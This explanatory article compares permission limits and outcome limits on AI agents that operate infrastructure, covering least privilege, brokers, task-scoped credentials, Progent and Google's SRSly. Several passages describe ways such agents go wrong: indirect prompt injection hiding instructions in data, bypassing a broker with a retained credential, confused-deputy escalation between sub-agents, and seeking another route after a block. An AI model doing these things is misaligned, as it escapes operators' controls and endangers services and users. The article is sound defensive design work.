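# Permission-based and outcome-based limits on AI agents that operate infrastructure

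## What is the difference between limiting what an agent may touch and limiting what may result?

Site reliability engineering is the work of keeping large computer services running, which includes monitoring them, diagnosing failures and repairing them while customers keep using them. Companies have started to give parts of this work to AI agents, programs in which a language model calls software tools in a loop until it has finished a task. Google runs one called AI Operator, and MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has made its own Ops Agent generally available. These agents can restart a service, move traffic between data centers, change a configuration or delete stored data, so the system's owners have to decide what to forbid. They can restrict what the agent touches or what state anyone's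 actions may leave the system in.

### How an operations agent acts

An operations agent starts by reading telemetry, the metrics, logs and request traces that a running system produces. It guesses what is wrong and proposes a command. The command goes to a control plane, the interfaces used to change the infrastructure. Examples include a cloud provider's API and the API of Kubernetes, software that many companies use to place and restart programs across a pool of machines. The command comes with a credential, a key or token that proves an identity and carries its permissions. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it covers and the period for which it is valid.

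*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 90 staged failures in live Kubernetes systems. The agents could query metrics, logs and traces, and run arbitrary commands through kubectl, Kubernetes' command line, which let them both inspect and change the system with the same tool. Even with this access, they repaired only 40.4% to 78.5% of the failures, depending on the pairing of agent and model. The benchmark *SRE-Marathon* (2026) adds a time limit. In its long continuous runs, the agent starts afresh every 120 seconds and has 110 seconds to work. If the time runs out, the agent's process ends but the live system keeps running, presumably with whatever changes the agent had made by then.

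Google's AI Operator works in a similar loop. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes it as a first responder to alerts that tests several explanations in parallel, picks a remedy, waits to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it doesn't. AI Operator sends each proposed remedy to a separate program, which checks the proposal and then carries it out. A trusted program between an agent and the control plane is a broker if it alone can make the change. If the agent keeps a working credential of its own, it can bypass the broker's checks.

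### Two tests on a proposed action

A permission limit is a rule on which actions an identity may take on which resources, whatever the result. Formally it is a function

P(identity, action, resource) → allow or deny.

An example of a permission is "the operations agent may take any web server out of service." The terms "principal" and "permission" go back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and a permission as a particular form of allowed access. Work on AI agents describes requests in much more detail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool call by seven items: the chain of people and programs on whose authority it happens, the operation, the target, the arguments,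 the delegated scope, the session, and the evidence of where the request came from. These items describe the call and its origin but don't include any measurement of the system that the call will change.

An outcome limit is a rule on which states of the system an action may lead to, whoever takes it and by whatever command. System state here means the facts about the infrastructure at one moment, such as running servers, load, stored data and configuration. Write s for the state now, T(s, action) for the state that follows the action, and G for the set of acceptable states. The test is then

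allow the action if T(s, action) is in G, and otherwise deny it.

G does not depend on who is acting, so an engineer, an agent and a nightly script all get the same answer. In practice, people write G as a list of invariants, which are conditions on system state that must hold at all times. Twitter, for example, says it protected its server clusters during maintenance by requiring a minimum number of healthy and active hosts, a minimum compute capacity and a minimum network bandwidth.

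This definition raises two problems that permission limits don't have. First, the checker has to predict T(s, action), because nobody can observe it before the action happens. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google requires any interface meant for agents to offer a dry run, which predicts a command's effect without carrying it out. Second, the system is often already outside G during an incident. Applied literally, the test would then refuse every action that doesn't return the system to G in a single step, even if the action improves the situation. A usable outcome limit has to allow actions that don't make the broken condition worse.

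He and Yu (2026) draw a related distinction in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*. Identity and access management, a cloud provider's permission system, determines whether an identity *can* call an API, but it cannot determine whether live evidence justifies the call. Justification differs from outcome, since a well-justified action can still end badly, but both depend on facts about the running system that a plain permission rule does not contain.

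### Least privilege

The standard advice for writing permission limits is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, who list it among eight design principles, ask that every program and user operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that having fewer privileged programs reduces unexpected interactions among them and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. The principle therefore guards against mistakes as well as intruders, so it also applies to an agent that means no harm but gets things wrong.

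Limiting what an agent may touch requires knowing its task. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a phone app has a fixed purpose and a developer who can list its permissions in advance, whereas an agent's task is given in ordinary language and can change from one sentence to the next. The smallest set of privileges the agent needs can't be determined until somebody has stated the task. Better enforcement doesn't determine that set either. *AC4A* (2026), a framework that attaches an agent's permissions to resources and checks them both on API calls and in the browser, leaves open what those permissions should be.

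### Twenty servers

Suppose twenty servers share a web service's traffic. Each can handle 100 requests a second, so together they can handle 2,000, and the current load is 1,500. An operations agent has permission to take any server out of service, which is sensible because removing a faulty server is a routine repair. Six servers then show errors in their logs, and the agent removes them one after another.

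An outcome limit for the same service might require 20% headroom, meaning capacity of at least 1.2 times the load. At a load of 1,500 requests a second, the service would need capacity for at least 1,800, or 18 servers.

| Servers removed | Capacity (requests/s) | Capacity relative to load | Permission limit | Outcome limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 33% above | – | – |
| 2 | 1,800 | 20% above | allows | allows |
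| 3 | 1,700 | 13% above | allows | refuses |
| 5 | 1,500 | equal | allows | refuses |
| 6 | 1,400 | 7% below | allows | refuses |

The permission limit allows all six removals and the service fails, whereas under the outcome limit the broker allows two and refuses the third. The shortfall of 100 requests a second would also grow, because clients usually retry requests that time out, which raises the load. In a similar failure in Clark and colleagues' benchmark, a brief stress on the processors makes requests time out, every client retries, and the service stays down after the stress ends.

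Least privilege does not help here. The agent's job was to take faulty servers out of service, and it had permission to do that and perhaps nothing else. Each removal used only the minimum privileges needed for the job, but the removals together caused the damage. The same pattern appears in a more varied sequence that He and Yu describe (open a firewall, widen a role, roll back a service, export logs), in which a reviewer might approve every step and still end up with an outage or a leak.

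Something close to the example happened at AWS on February 28, 2017, with a person instead of an agent. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an authorized member of the team behind S3, the company's storage service, was following an established playbook to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. One input to the command was wrong, so it removed a larger set of servers, which supported two other subsystems. Both needed a full restart, and S3 in that region was not back to normal until four hours and seventeen minutes after the command. The remedies AWS lists don't change the permission, since removing capacity is part of how it runs the service. Instead, AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to enforce an outcome limit, which stops it from taking any subsystem below its minimum required capacity.

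A permission to remove at most two servers matches the outcome limit only near the load for which someone chose that number. At a load of 1,500, both limits allow the same removals. At night, when the load is 600, the service needs only 8 of its 20 servers to keep 20% headroom, so the cap blocks ten further removals that are safe. Each of those is a false denial, the blocking of an action that would have been safe and useful. At a load of 1,700, the service needs 21 servers and has 20, so no removal is safe, but the cap still permits two.

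The cap also counts only one agent's removals, so two agents capped at two servers each can remove four without either breaking its rule. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) separates local invariants, which a single worker can uphold because it owns all the relevant state, from cross-cutting invariants such as a shared budget of $100,000, which need an overseer that can see every worker's share. Server capacity is cross-cutting. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on agent authorization, name "aggregation bounds" as one of two principal remaining gaps, so current permission systems seem to have no settled way of limiting totals.

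Now suppose the agent reads a customer's password from a database while looking for the cause of the errors. Twenty servers are still running. In the notation above, a read doesn't change the state, so T(s, read) = s, and the outcome limit allows the read if s was acceptable. This is true for every choice of G, so adding more invariants can't fix the problem. Under a permission limit that doesn't let the agent read that table, the broker or the database refuses the request.

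The argument no longer applies if the system's state includes who has seen what. But the checker would then have to track information after its release, into the agent's working memory and out again through anything the agent writes. Saltzer and Schroeder called this putting strings on information, and found that few systems attempted it and that their mechanisms were incomplete. The hazard arises in ordinary operations work, since exporting diagnostic logs is a normal step in an investigation and logs can contain personal data.

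### From pure permission to pure outcome

The two kinds of limit are the ends of a range, and the server example shows how to travel along it. Taking one server out of service turns n servers into n − 1. The requirement that capacity be at least 1.2 times the load *afterwards* is therefore the same as a condition on the state *beforehand*:

the agent may remove a server if 100 × (n − 1) ≥ 1.2 × load.

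At a load of 1,500, this means at least 19 servers must be running. A precondition is a condition on system state that must hold when an action takes effect. A permission with a precondition attached includes an identity, an action and a resource, like any permission limit, but also a measurement of the system.

Rules of this mixed sort are common. Saltzer and Schroeder already considered a file that users may open only on weekdays between nine and four. Perot and Schulman (2018), in *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints*, give the rule that one may reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it, an example from the service that Google uses to check such conditions. Five versions of one rule show the steps between the ends:

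| Rule | What the test depends on |
|---|---|
| The agent may restart web servers | identity, action, resource |
| … on weekdays between nine and four | the same, and the clock |
| … if nothing is running on the server | the same, and the state of that server |
| … if 18 other servers stay healthy | the same, and the state of the whole pool |
| The pool always has 1.2 times the capacity that the load needs | the state of the pool, and nothing else |

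The rules in the last two rows look similar but have different effects. If the agent edits a configuration file to lower the number of servers from 20 to 14, the fourth rule does not apply, because nothing was restarted, but the fifth still forbids the result. Each rule in the table takes in more facts about the system than the one above it, and the last also blocks ways of causing the forbidden result that whoever wrote the rule had not thought of. Preconditions give the same protection only if someone lists every action that can reduce capacity and states the effect of each correctly. After the S3 failure, AWS added a minimum-capacity check to one tool and then had to audit its other operational tools for similar checks.

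The timing of the check also matters. If two agents each see 19 healthy servers and each remove one, both pass the test, but only 17 remain. In He and Yu's design, the broker compares the live state with the evidence behind the approval a second time, immediately before it acts, and abandons the action if the two differ too much. This leaves less time for a conflicting change to occur between the check and the action. To rule out such conflicts entirely, the broker would have to handle conflicting changes one at a time.

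### Coverage, brittleness and operator burden

Comparing the two kinds of limit requires three tests. One is coverage, the share of important harms that a limit can stop. The examples of the overloaded service and the stolen password show that each kind of limit misses some harms, and that the two kinds miss different ones.

Brittleness is how badly a limit fails when its rules are incomplete, wrong or old. A limit can fail by refusing something safe or by letting through something harmful. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should start from no access and grant exceptions, because a mistake in a list of what is allowed usually causes a refusal, which someone soon notices, while a mistake in a list of exclusions lets things through, perhaps unnoticed. Permission limits normally list what is allowed. Outcome limits normally list the states to avoid, so by the same reasoning they will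 tend to fail silently when a harmful state is left off the list. Outcome limits can also refuse safe actions, because they rely on a record of the system's state. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) studies a gate that blocks an agent's actions when they conflict with recorded state, and reports that the gate refuses correct actions when the record is wrong. Those trials used synthetic office-style projects, so they show that this can happen but not how often it would happen in a data center.

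Operator burden is the work that a limit makes for the people who run the system: writing the rules, keeping them current, approving exceptions, and finding out why the broker has refused a repair. The 1975 paper's principle of psychological acceptability applies here too. People make fewer mistakes when a protection mechanism matches their own picture of what they want to protect than when they must translate that picture into a very different language. An engineer who wants the service to stay up is thinking of an outcome, and must translate it into a list of API calls to write it as permissions. Keeping an agent out of customers' passwords is naturally expressed as a permission, and would need translating only if the engineer had to write it as a limit on outcomes.

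## How are an agent's permissions cut down to its task?

When a company first connects an agent to its systems, it often reuses existing access, such as an engineer's login or a long-lived key made for a nightly script. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives the agent a broad "Reader" role because the work seems to involve only reading. When the work grows to include fixing what the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it meant to and rarely reviews it later. A company can instead replace the standing role with a credential made for one piece of work.

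### From a standing role to a credential for one task

The agent first needs its own identity. Microsoft recommends one with a named human owner and a written purpose. If several agents share a key, it's impossible to tell from the logs which one acted, and withdrawing the key from one agent cuts off the others too. An agent working for a particular person should not pose as that person. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe growing agreement on "on-behalf-of" credentials, which prove both who the agent is and what somebody has authorised it to do.

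The identity then gets a role, which is a bundle of permissions. Microsoft advises building roles around small units of work instead of teams, and separating read access from write access. An operations agent would have one role for reading metrics and logs and another for restarting or removing servers.

Even a small role covers every task of its kind. A session policy is an extra rule that the company attaches to a credential for one task, and it can only take permissions away. In the design that Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, sets out for the network company Cloudflare, somebody writes a template for each kind of task in advance. When a task starts, the system intersects the template with the authority of whoever started it and with the agent's own authority, then applies any rules that the owners of the resources have set. Leaving those owners' rules aside,

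effective permissions = agent's role ∩ starter's authority ∩ task policy.

Suppose the engineer on call for a web service asks an agent to look into errors there:

| Permission | Agent's role | Engineer | Task policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the web service's logs | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Remove web servers | yes | yes | yes | allowed |
| Change the web configuration | yes | yes | no | denied |
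| Remove billing servers | yes | no | no | denied |
| Restore a web database from backup | no | yes | yes | denied |

The last row is an unintended denial. Whoever wrote the task policy expected the agent to restore backups, but the role doesn't include that permission. An intersection protects against one list that permits too much, because an action is allowed only if every list permits it. For the same reason, a permission missing from just one list is enough to block a repair.

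The credential should also be short-lived. Silverlock's expires no later than the task. It works only with a secret key held by the harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, so a thief who copies the credential alone can't use it. The harness can renew the credential but can't extend the task beyond its maximum lifetime. This limit is awkward in operations, because nobody knows how long an outage will last, and an expiry during a repair could leave a service partly reconfigured.

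Finally, the company must be able to withdraw the credential early. Microsoft advises teams to rehearse this, including disabling the agent's identity and replacing its keys. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that revocation is never quite instant, because the change takes time to spread, some systems hold cached copies of a token, and requests already under way finish under the old permissions.

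### Tools, arguments, data and sub-agents

Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with a classic access token that covers the user's repositories. The agent can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can reach. To summarise one repository's open issues, it would need only two of those tools, both read-only, and no access to any other repository.

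The crudest way to limit an agent's permissions is to remove tools from the list that the model sees. This does little for an operations agent whose one tool accepts any command, like kubectl in Clark and colleagues' benchmark. The broker then has to check each call and its arguments, in a form that rules can usefully describe. Christodorescu and colleagues discuss agents that operate a web browser through clicks and keystrokes. Rules about clicks would be meaningless, so the sandbox ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce. By the same reasoning, a rule for an operations agent is easier to write for a Kubernetes API request, which names an operation and a resource, than for the text of a shell command. Silverlock adds that the broker must freeze the request before checking it and then execute the frozen version, or the arguments could change after approval.

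The data an agent reads can also trigger a cut in its permissions. In Silverlock's "Trust Ratchet", when an agent reads protected data, the harness holds back the response and removes whatever permissions the policy lists for that event, such as sending anything to outside addresses. It releases the data only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change, and the permissions don't return during that task. An agent that reads a customer's password while diagnosing errors would still have the password, but it would have fewer ways to send it anywhere. The cut can also block harmless work. An agent that has opened a log containing personal data might no longer be able to contact a supplier's support desk about the fault.

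Sub-agents' permissions also need to be limited to their tasks, because an agent may hand part of its work to another agent with a different credential. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes from one agent to the next. Otherwise an agent can become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own authority to do something its requester had no right to do. For instance, a sub-agent that is only allowed to read logs could ask a deployment agent to roll back a release. If the broker checks only the deployment agent's credential, it will allow the rollback. The broker has to check the authority of the whole chain of agents, but Silverlock concedes that existing standards handle one handover better than several.

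### Progent

Writing such rules by hand for every task would take more work than most agents save. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write them and use ordinary deterministic software to enforce them. Their system sits between an agent and its tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For the web service with twenty servers, two rules might be:

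allow remove_server when pool = "web" and count ≤ 2

forbid remove_server when pool = "billing"

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent applies the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. Because the conditions refer only to the tool's arguments, no rule can refer to the current load on the servers. Progent is therefore a fine-grained permission limit.

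Each rule also has a fallback that determines what happens after a block. Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message in place of the tool's result. The default message includes the reason for the block and an instruction to continue the task with other tools or arguments. This is sensible for a blocked email, but if Progent has just stopped an operations agent from removing a third server, the message might encourage the agent to look for another way to reduce capacity, such as editing a configuration file. The policy would have to cover that route as well.

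The policy changes as the task goes on. In Shi and colleagues' running example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice requests. A language model uses this instruction to write a first policy that allows only one email search. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes a wider policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes a narrower policy that permits posts only to that name.

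A proposal to widen the policy is risky, because the email that prompted it could have come from an attacker. Progent limits this in two ways. The model first decides whether an update is needed at all without seeing what the tool returned. If it then writes a new policy, an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true, compares the new policy with the old. Write A(P) for the set of tool calls that policy P allows. The solver tests whether

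A(new) ⊆ A(old),

meaning that there is no tool and no choice of arguments that the new policy would allow and the old one would block. If the test succeeds, Progent applies the update automatically. If it fails, the update is an expansion and needs approval, from a person or from a rule set in advance. A fooled language model can still propose a bad expansion, but can't put it into effect by itself.

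Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent will read. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, Slack, travel and office tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. The agents completed about as many of their real tasks as before. The main runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is easier to fool than later ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent reduced that to 0.5%.

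These figures assume a careless user who approves every expansion. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings on AgentDojo. Writing a policy once from the user's request and never updating it was enough to cut successful attacks to 2.5%. Applying the narrowing updates and refusing all expansions stopped the most attacks of any automatic setting. Approving all expansions let slightly more attacks through, but agents finished more tasks than under the fixed policy. With a human reviewer, no attacks succeeded, although the experiment assumed the reviewer would never approve, say, payments to an unknown recipient. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, probably in part because the experimenters had allowed harmless read-only tools for all AgentDojo tasks from the start.

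All of Progent's security results concern hostile instructions, and they apply only partly to honest mistakes. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs, and they excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo runs. Mistaken repairs often stay within those permissions too. For example, an agent that wrongly removes six web servers, one call at a time, satisfies the rule above on every call. A permission rule may still stop a mistake that goes outside the task. The faulty command in the 2017 S3 outage affected more than the intended subsystem, and a rule restricting its arguments to that subsystem might well have blocked it. Nobody has measured how common each kind of mistake is among operations agents. AgentDojo scores whether the user's task gets done, and it has no live service for an agent to damage.

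### Deriving permissions from the task's text

Progent's results don't show how often an automatically written policy fits an honest task. Noyan (2026) measured this in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, using 600 invented requests from six departments of a fictional company. Each request was labeled with the fewest permissions, out of fifteen, that would do the job. The permissions included reading a database and sending email outside the company. A classifier had to predict the labeled permissions from the text of the request before any work began.

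Noyan trained a small language model, RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The model gives each permission a confidence score, and the system grants the permission if the score is at least 0.7 for the riskiest permissions, 0.5 for the middle group and 0.3 for the safest. Noyan also tested two other classifiers on the same 100 requests, a simple statistical model based on word frequencies and Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model with six worked examples in its instructions.

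| Classifier | Tasks with at least one excess permission | Tasks with at least one missing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% |

If a task is missing a permission it needs, the agent can be wrongly denied access, and then the task fails or somebody has to grant more. With RoBERTa this affects about one task in five (95% confidence interval roughly 14% to 30%, based on 100 test requests). Claude Haiku halves the rate but nearly doubles the share of tasks that receive a permission they don't need. Stricter thresholds reduce unneeded permissions but leave more tasks without ones they need. When Noyan required a score of 0.8 for every permission, RoBERTa left 27% of tasks without a permission they needed.

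Noyan had set two conditions for real use in advance. Fewer than 10% of tasks could have a missing permission, and precision had to be at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the fifteen. No setting of any classifier met both conditions. At the settings Noyan recommends, three kinds of read access made up 58% of the excess permissions. The missing permissions were spread almost evenly over twelve types, so no single extra rule would fix them.

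The experiment's most favourable figure is the share of an unrestricted agent's permissions that were removed, weighted by risk. Limiting each department to its role removed 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4%. But the measure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Adding the role limit to the classifier improved the score only by removing needed permissions from two tasks.

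Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests in the same task. With the RoBERTa classifier working, these rules were never triggered. If the classifier failed, they would apply to a department's whole role. Tested that way, they blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data analysis. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the role included both. Noyan concludes that such rules should apply to the permissions an agent uses during a task rather than to those it holds, but has not yet tested that version.

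This experiment measures the scoping system's errors on office requests in which people say fairly plainly what they want. Unlike the Progent benchmarks, it contains no attacks. It also doesn't test operations mistakes, because no agent ran and nothing could break. An alert that a service has become slow gives a classifier much less information than these requests do, so missing permissions would probably be more common with such alerts.

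### When the plan changes

Designs differ in what happens when an agent discovers partway through a task that it needs more permissions. In Silverlock's design, a task never gains permissions, and wider work has to start as a new task with fresh authorisation. Progent lets the same task gain permissions if somebody approves. Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege, in which the agent can obtain some extra permissions immediately, but only for a limited time and at a price.

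The agent permanently holds a small baseline. Its owner sets a wider envelope, from which the agent may borrow, and the organisation's security team sets a ceiling, a list of combinations that no agent may ever hold together. Each extra permission has a weight, for instance 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Heavier permissions expire sooner. With the authors' example settings the agent may keep a read permission for 60 minutes and a write permission for 20. While it holds extra permissions, it pays from a budget that refills slowly:

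cost per minute = s × Σ (h × w),

where w is a permission's weight and the sum runs over everything the agent has borrowed. The factor h starts at 1 and rises with each recent request, including refused ones. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. The main one consists of untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. A session with one of the three has s = 1.5 and a session with two has s = 3. The system refuses the third outright. A session keeps these properties even after the permission that brought them has expired, because the agent may still remember what it read.

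In the proposal's worked example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public code repository. Because it already handles untrusted input, the charge for read access is 1.5 units a minute. The agent reads for 6 minutes to find the fault, which uses 9 units. It then borrows write access, which opens a channel to the outside and raises the total charge to about 14 units a minute, and returns everything after another 6 minutes. The whole repair uses 93 units. Borrowing read and write access together for 20 minutes at the start would have used 12 units a minute, or 240 in total, and left the agent able to write for more than three times as long. The proposal's main novelty is that the agent sees these charges before it chooses. In most current systems, an agent learns that a permission is excessive only when somebody refuses it, if at all. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios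 in which 6 of 11 agents picked a needlessly powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

The budget strictly limits how much extra authority an agent can hold, whatever the model does. In the example, it starts at 600 units and refills at 5 a minute, so the agent can use at most 900 in the first hour, enough for write access to five repositories for the full hour. This limits exposure but not damage, since an agent can delete a database in a few seconds. The authors accept this and would put irreversible actions under the ceiling or require approval for each use.

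We don't yet know whether any of this helps. The numbers come from an illustrative simulation of one honest task and one attack, and nobody has yet shown that a language model will limit its requests when it sees prices. The rising price of repeated requests looks like a weakness for operations work. During a large outage, an agent may legitimately need many permissions within a few minutes, and the formula treats that burst the same way as an attack. The system would pass the excess requests to the owner in one batch, when the owner is busiest.

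### An agent without a fixed function

All these methods assume that a task has a smallest sufficient set of permissions and that a person or program can find it. The main objection to least privilege for agents is that a general agent has no fixed function from which to derive that set, unlike the phone app in Christodorescu and colleagues' comparison. A reviewer also cannot find the set by analysing the program, because the agent decides its steps as it runs.

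The usual reply is that permissions can follow the task, since each task has a fixed function even if the agent does not. Noyan argues that companies settled for broad roles only because changing a person's access for every job takes somebody's time. An agent's task arrives as text, which a classifier can process in a fraction of a second. On this view, the objection rules out a single permanent set of permissions but not least privilege.

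The reply works best when the request specifies the action and the resource, such as an instruction to comment on a particular issue. A request to find out why a service is slow doesn't specify the faulty part or the repair. The cause may be in a database, a network setting or a recent release, and each repair needs different permissions. The scope then has to depend on the investigation instead of the request, and a person or a rule has to allow or refuse each expansion based on what the agent has found so far. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a more secure option, which is to clear the agent's context when the task changes and predict its permissions again. This prevents untrusted data from influencing the new policy, but during an outage it would also erase the agent's diagnosis.

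## How are limits on system state written and checked?

A limit on system state is based on the service rather than the agent's task. Writing one requires knowing how many servers the service needs, which machines must not go down together, and how much disruption users will tolerate. Google has used one central service to check such limits since 2009. When Perot and Schulman presented that central service in 2018, they began with two accidents in which routine maintenance affected far more machines than anyone intended.

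### Google's constraint service

The service, SRSly, answers one kind of request. Before a maintenance program changes anything, it calls

Check(Entity, Intent) → (yes or no, reason).

The entity is what the change would affect, such as a rack switch, and the intent is the operation, such as an upgrade. The published call has no field for the caller's identity.

SRSly gathers data about the entity, looks up the constraints that apply to the entity and intent, and evaluates them. If one fails, SRSly returns no and the reason. If all pass, it records the approval and returns yes. Constraints that count recent or current operations depend on that record.

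Perot and Schulman advise engineers to find the constraints by listing the workflows that change production and working out how much damage each could do. Engineers then look for suitable thresholds in the service-level objectives (SLOs), which are measurable targets such as answering 99.9% of requests within half a second. SRSly's general aim, keeping production running within its SLOs, is an outcome. But engineers attach the constraints to workflows they have listed, so a workflow nobody thought of may have no constraint.

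A program can bypass SRSly by ignoring a refusal or by never requesting approval. To prevent this, Perot and Schulman sketch a certificate that ties the approval to the system about to change, presumably so that this system can reject any change that lacks a certificate. Engineers can override SRSly, for instance to roll out an urgent security patch faster than the usual limits allow. An override can force an approval or a refusal, disable a constraint or change its numbers, and it expires automatically.

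### Five kinds of constraint

SRSly's constraints follow five patterns. The tunneling load balancers in the examples were switches that handled all traffic entering a data center, and a content delivery network (CDN) keeps copies of popular files close to users.

| Pattern | Google's example | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Retire at most 1% of a data center's tunneling load balancers per hour | the pace of an action |
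| Concurrency limit | At most 5% of a data center's CDN machines may be rebooting at once | part of the system state |
| Policy check | Reboot a machine only if no virtual machines are running on it | the outcome for one machine |
| Service health check | Don't affect Google Web Search if its on-call engineer was paged recently | the state in which an action may start |
| Automatic braking | Don't upgrade rack switches if recent upgrades broke some | repetition of damage already seen |

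The rate limit gives people time to notice a fault, but it doesn't protect any state. At 1% of the original number per hour, a faulty script could retire every load balancer in 100 hours without breaking the rule. Czapiński and Wolafka (2019) distinguish rate limits from safety checks in *Zero Touch Prod*, a talk about a later Google program for safer changes. Their rate limits confine the immediate damage to a part of production, while a safety check might prevent anyone from stopping a service that still has user traffic.

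A concurrency limit is closer to an outcome limit because it bounds part of the system's state at each moment. But the example, as worded, counts only machines that are rebooting. If another 10% of the CDN machines have crashed, the rule still lets 5% reboot, leaving 15% down.

The policy check uses a precondition to limit an outcome, the loss of a running virtual machine. The health check also has a precondition, but it doesn't restrict the action's result, so this rule alone would permit an action that breaks Web Search as long as the service was healthy beforehand. The rule keeps new risks away from a service that is already unhealthy, which suits routine maintenance. It would suit an incident-response agent badly, because the on-call engineer has usually just been paged when the agent has something to repair. The constraint's author could avoid this problem by using the intent field to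 treat repairs differently from upgrades.

Automatic braking responds to outcomes that have already happened, so some switches have to break before it takes effect. It works even if nobody knows why upgrades break switches.

### Before, during or after the change

A checker can test a predicted state before the change, the recorded state as the change takes effect, or the observed state afterwards.

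Testing a prediction requires a model of effects, that is, a way to compute T(s, action). For a server removal, the model is subtraction. For a change to a network's configuration, it is much harder, and unexpected side effects have often caused outages. Liu, Scott and colleagues, in *CAPA*, describe how Google avoids most of this prediction in the networks inside its data centers. A program must first "drain" the equipment it wants to change, which means moving traffic off it, even if its engineers believe the change won't disturb anything. The checker then only has to predict the effect of the drain:

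remaining capacity ≥ threshold, for every relevant cross-section.

A cross-section is a set of links that traffic between two parts of the network has to use, such as all the links from a data center to the outside. The checker tests several overlapping cross-sections, because a network can have enough capacity in total while one block of it is nearly cut off. If a drain would break the condition, the program has to wait. The reconfiguration after a drain may still go wrong in an unforeseen way, but the failure then mostly affects equipment without traffic. This approach requires Google to keep spare capacity.

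Any prediction also starts from a state that the checker read a moment earlier, so two agents that each see 19 healthy servers can each take one offline and leave 17. To prevent this, the control plane has to read the current total, test it with the change included, and store the new total in one atomic operation, which no other change can interrupt. CAPA's drain request serves a similar purpose. Liu and colleagues call it a semaphore, a shared counter from which each program must take capacity before proceeding, so several operations can run at once as long as enough capacity remains.

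An atomic write protects only facts that the control plane stores. The number of servers can be such a fact, but the load can't, because customers change it without going through the control plane. A check at the moment of a change can therefore guarantee that the control plane's records show 18 servers, but not that the system will still have 20% headroom a minute later.

Checking afterwards needs no model and can catch effects that nobody predicted. However, it requires a working way to undo changes, and some harm has usually occurred before the check detects a problem. Liu and colleagues note that user-side measurements, such as the share of requests that succeed, reveal a failure whatever its cause, but only once the service has begun to degrade. When many changes are under way, it may be unclear which one to reverse. Some failures also prevent rollback, such as outages that wipe data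 or cut off access to the system that needs repair.

The choice of measurement also matters, because a monitor that watches for errors can react too late. Suppose an agent removes a third server from the pool of twenty at a load of 1,500 requests a second. Capacity falls to 1,700, but the service still answers every request, so the monitor would not undo the removal. It would react only at the sixth removal, when capacity drops below the load. Putting that server back might not be enough by then, because rolling back a configuration restores only part of the system's earlier state, and clients' retries can keep the service down.

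### Quotas and disruption budgets in Kubernetes

Kubernetes users encounter simple outcome limits every day. The basic unit in Kubernetes is a pod, which is one running copy of a program. Teams usually work in separate namespaces, which are named partitions of a cluster.

A resource quota limits the total resources one namespace may use. The official Kubernetes documentation page *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a cluster with 32 GiB of memory and 16 processor cores. Team A may use 20 GiB and 10 cores, team B may use 10 GiB and 4 cores, and the administrator keeps the rest in reserve. According to the tutorial *Resource Quotas & LimitRanges*, the control plane intercepts each request to create or update a pod and computes what the namespace's total would be afterwards. It refuses the request if that total exceeds the quota, and otherwise records the new usage. This is a simple case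 of the earlier formal test, where the model of effects is addition and G is the set of totals within the quota.

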